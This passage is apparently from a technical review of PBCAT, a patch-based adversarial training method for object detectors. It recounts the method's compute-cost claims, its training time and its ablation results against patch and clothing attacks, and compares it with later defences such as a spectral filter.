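PBCAT combines patches on individual objects with faint noise over the whole image. For each batch, it gives every object a 50% chance of carrying a square patch with sides 0.28 times the diagonal of the object's bounding box. It draws the patch's position at random around the centre of the box. Each repeat then has four steps:

1. Run the batch forward and backward once to get gradients for the weights and for every pixel.
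2. Update the weights.
3. Move each patch pixel by 8 colour levels and each pixel of the image-wide noise by 4, in the direction that raises the loss. Clip the patch to within 64 levels of the original image and the noise to within 4.
4. Divide each patch into an 8×8 grid, average the size of the gradient in each cell, and keep the 32 cells with the largest averages. The other cells show the original image again, with only the faint noise.

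If $M$ is the mask that marks the remaining cells, the next repeat trains on

$$x' = x + M\odot\delta_{\text{patch}} + \delta_{\text{noise}}.$$

On a square box, the full patch covers 16% of the area and the remaining cells cover 8%. On a box twice as tall as it is wide, such as that of a standing person, they cover 20% and 10%. Wu and colleagues also used gradients to find sensitive areas, but they ran an extra forward and backward pass to compute those gradients, whereas PBCAT reuses gradients it already has.

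The limit of 64 levels makes these training patches much weaker than real ones. A printed patch can replace a mid-grey pixel with black or white, but a PBCAT patch can lighten or darken it by only a quarter of the colour range. Reaching that limit takes eight steps in the same direction. Li and colleagues lowered the limit to 32 levels for the two other detectors they trained. They varied the size of the patch, the number of cells and the share of cells to keep, but report no results for patches with the full range of colours.

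### Recounting the cost table

Li and colleagues argue that earlier methods would take too much compute on detectors, and support this with formulas for the number of passes per optimization step. PBCAT needs one. For the others, the formulas are:

- $n\times k\times(1+t)$ for Rao and colleagues, with $k$ attack steps and $t$ positions tried after each;
- $n\times(t+k)$ for Wu and colleagues, who try $t$ positions first;
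- $n\times(p+1)$ for Metzen and colleagues, who compare $p$ patches from their pool.

All three counts grow with $n$, the number of objects in the image, but most of that growth is unnecessary. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, so the patches on all the objects can be updated at once. PBCAT does this, and the older methods could too.

Position searches are less straightforward. A trainer could shift all the patches in one forward pass and compare each object's own part of the loss, but a neighbouring patch might also affect that loss, which would make the search approximate but still usable.

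The formula for Metzen and colleagues' method also differs from their own count. With five draws from the pool, it gives six passes per object, one for each draw and one for a single attack step. It overstates the compute for the draws, which need no backward pass, and omits four attack steps and the weight update.

The table below applies the formulas to an image with seven objects, using settings from the original papers. The recount assumes that all the patches are updated together and that positions are tested for all objects at once. It includes the weight update and counts a forward pass alone as a third of a forward-backward pass.

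| Method | Settings | Published formula | Recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 25 steps, 4 directions | 875 | 59.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, gradient-guided | 50 steps, 30 positions | 560 | 62.0 |
| Metzen and colleagues | 5 draws, 5 steps | 42 | 7.7 |
| PBCAT | 1 step | 1 | 1 |

Even if Rao and colleagues' search tested positions for one object at a time, it would take about 259 passes, less than a third of the published figure. PBCAT still takes far fewer passes than any of the other methods, but its advantage over the pool method is closer to eightfold than fortyfold. Part of that advantage comes from doing less work on each patch, since a PBCAT patch gets one attack step, from a single pass, while a pool patch gets five steps.

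Li and colleagues left all three methods out of the robustness comparison. The recount also weakens the case for doing so, as does Metzen and colleagues' traffic-light detector.

### Training hours and the robust backbone

Li and colleagues timed PBCAT on eight RTX 3090 GPUs. Training a Faster R-CNN detector took 44 hours, compared with 34 for AdvOD, the group's earlier method, which trains detectors on image-wide noise alone. FCOS took 38 hours instead of 26, and DN-DETR took 48 instead of 32. They attribute these increases of 29% to 50% mainly to selecting patch locations on the CPU. Moving that work to the GPUs could shorten training.

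The baseline in these timings is adversarial training. The paper's main text describes PBCAT's cost as comparable to standard training, while its appendix calls it comparable to standard adversarial training. The paper gives no measured time for standard training, so the main text's claim is based on the number of passes. Training lasted 48 epochs. If that figure includes the eight repeats, as the pseudo-code suggests, the detector went through COCO only six times.

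PBCAT also starts from a robust backbone, the part of the detector that extracts features from the image. Li and colleagues used a public ResNet-50 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. PBCAT's own training took about 350 GPU-hours, which doesn't include training this backbone. Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 in about 700 GPU-hours with two PGD steps, or about 200 with free training. They used older P100 processors, so the comparison is loose, but making the backbone could take as much compute as training the detector.

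Li and colleagues consider a robust backbone necessary for successful adversarial training of detectors. In their tests, an older noise-trained detector without a robust backbone scored 1.4 AP against adversarial clothing with a repeating pattern, compared with 30.5 for AdvOD. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the backbone may not explain the whole gap.

This requirement limits which detectors can use PBCAT with little compute. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family because no robust backbones were available for it, and training one was beyond their scope. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), Zhang, Chang and colleagues later tried noise training on YOLOv8. Its original backbone led to a severe trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, so they replaced it with a ResNet-50. The new detector scored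 66.3 AP on clean photographs of people, compared with 96.0 for a noise-trained Faster R-CNN.

### Patches alone gave no protection

Li and colleagues tested the detectors on finding people under three attacks, each optimized against the finished detector. AdvPatch puts a universal patch on every person. AdvTexture covers a person's clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT with camouflage. For the clothing attacks, they rendered a 3D figure into background photographs. The table combines the main results for Faster R-CNN with those for versions of PBCAT that leave something out. Scores are AP on a scale from 0 to 100:

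| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Noise and whole patches | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Noise and a random half of the cells | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Noise and the half with the largest gradients (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone took little compute but gave no protection, even against patches. The detector scored 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly below an undefended detector. Adding faint noise to the whole image during training raised the score to 72.8, compared with 56.1 for noise without patches, so the patches helped only in combination with noise.

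Clean accuracy hardly suffered. PBCAT scored 95.4 on clean photographs from the Inria dataset, compared with 96.2 for the undefended detector.

Li and colleagues do not explain why patches alone failed. The training patches may have been too weak, with one small step per update and a limit of 64 levels. Catastrophic overfitting is also possible, in which case the detector learned to resist only one-step patches. Testing the patch-only detector with its own training attack would help to distinguish these explanations. A high score would point to overfitting, while a low one would mean that the detector had not learned to resist even the weak patches. Either way, the result doesn't show that training with longer patch attacks would fail on detectors.

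Adding whole patches to noise training lowered AP against clothing attacks, from 30.5 to 24.9 for AdvTexture and from 39.6 to 19.5 for AdvCaT. Choosing cells by gradient reversed the drop. Random cells gave an AP of only 14.2 against AdvTexture, so breaking up the square was not enough by itself.

The best share of cells to keep is less certain. Under AdvPatch, AP was 51.3 with the top 30% of cells, 77.6 with 50%, 63.0 with 70% and 72.8 with the whole patch. There is no obvious reason why keeping 70% should be worse than keeping half or all of them. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Li and colleagues also report two AdvTexture scores for what appears to be the same PBCAT detector, 60.2 in the main results and 63.3 in the comparison of the method's parts, without explaining the difference. Gaps of about three points therefore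 mean little here.

Training with larger patches did not help against larger attacks. With a 4×4 grid, doubling the side length of the training patch lowered AP from 78.3 to 63.4 under AdvPatch and from 50.8 to 24.6 under AdvTexture. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches hide too much of the object for the detector to learn from, which is one reason they covered the rest of the image with faint noise instead.

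### Other detectors and other attacks

PBCAT's gains vary widely between detectors. FCOS trained with PBCAT scored 58.0 AP under AdvPatch, only four points above the undefended detector's 53.9. Noise training alone had lowered the score to 29.9, so most of the gain from adding patches only made up for that loss. PBCAT helped FCOS much more against AdvTexture, raising AP from 0.0 to 55.1. DN-DETR gained most under AdvPatch and AdvCaT, where its AP rose from under 3 to about 56, but it reached only 16.8 under AdvTexture.

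AdvPatch and the clothing attacks use one universal pattern. Li and colleagues also ran a 200-step attack that optimizes a separate patch for every object in a COCO photograph. AP under this attack, averaged over all 80 object categories, was 18.4 for the undefended Faster R-CNN, 30.7 for AdvOD and 37.8 for PBCAT. PBCAT's improvement over AdvOD, which trains on noise, was about seven points, compared with 21 under AdvPatch.

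Li and colleagues kept the original settings of AdvPatch and the clothing attacks, and report no restarts, patches initialized from photographs, or gradient-free search. Patches made for one PBCAT detector damaged the others less than patches made directly for those detectors. This is expected if the gradients were still useful to an attacker, but it does not show that the attacks found the most damaging patches.

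Li and colleagues also ran their detector on videos of people wearing real AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, and it found the wearer in most frames. This is weak evidence for PBCAT in particular, because a detector with noise training alone scored 99.0 and 100.0 AP when Zhang and colleagues tested 192 frames for each type of clothing. The clothes in those videos were designed to fool undefended detectors, which makes them much easier to resist.

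### Work since PBCAT

No outside group appears to have tested PBCAT by late 2026. The closest comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, four of whom had worked on PBCAT. They took the same noise-trained Faster R-CNN that served as PBCAT's baseline and put a filter in front of it. The filter splits the image into detail at several scales, blurs places where the detail is unusually strong, and sends the result to the detector. They left PBCAT out of their tables, but the scores for noise training agree with Li and colleagues' to within 1.5 points, so comparing the two papers is reasonable:

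| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Noise training and filter | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | – | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The filter needs no extra training and scores about ten points higher than PBCAT on two of the three shared attacks. However, it moves the computation from training to inference, where the full version takes 2.5 times as long per image as the detector alone. A version that applies the filter only once per image adds 3.6% to the detector's time and scores 78.9 under AdvPatch, about the same as PBCAT.

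Noise training is essential here too. When an attacker kept the patch's contrast too low for the filter to detect, a detector with the filter scored 58.8 after normal training and 92.7 after noise training. These scores come from three adaptive attacks that Zhang and colleagues designed themselves, so the filter needs independent testing as much as PBCAT does.

PBCAT has not been tested against AdvTshirt, which uses a larger patch that bends with the fabric of a shirt. Noise training gave almost no protection against AdvTshirt, with an AP of 9.6 compared with 8.9 for an undefended detector. AdvTshirt would be a useful test of whether PBCAT's small, low-contrast training patches prepare a detector for a large patch with the full range of colours.

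PBCAT may also teach a detector to use patches as markers for objects, as training on the IPG patches may have done. *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in adversarially trained person detectors, one of which reported a person in 46.9% of tests that showed only an adversarial texture. Training the detector to distinguish people wearing the texture from the texture alone reduced this to 7.3%. PBCAT varies where a patch sits on an object but never trains on patches away from objects, so it does nothing to discourage this shortcut. Its published tests would not reveal the problem, because they always place adversarial patterns on a person or another object.
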